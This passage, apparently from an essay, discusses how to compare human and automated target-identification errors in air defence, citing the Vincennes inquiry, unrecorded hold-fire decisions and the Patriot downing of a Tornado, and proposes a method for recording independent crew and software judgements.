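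Including decisions to hold fire would make the comparison fairer, but armed forces seldom publish them. The Vincennes inquiry mentions two from the weeks before the disaster, but only as background. On 2 July USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 without shooting. On 8 June USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. A British Airways flight answered, turned as the ship directed and came close to hitting another airliner. Because nobody fired, a list of wrongful shots would omit this near-collision.

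People and machines rarely make errors separately. An analyst could blame the Tornado's loss on Patriot's criteria, on the crew that accepted them or on the failed IFF. Air forces may also give software the clear cases and people the doubtful ones, which would make people look less accurate than the software because their cases were harder.

An air force could make a better comparison by borrowing from Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. During ordinary patrols, it could record the crew's and the software's judgements of every doubtful contact before either received the other's, including contacts where nobody fired. It could later establish which judgement was right when the contact was an airliner, but when a fighter locked on and turned away, it would often not know what the pilot had meant to do.
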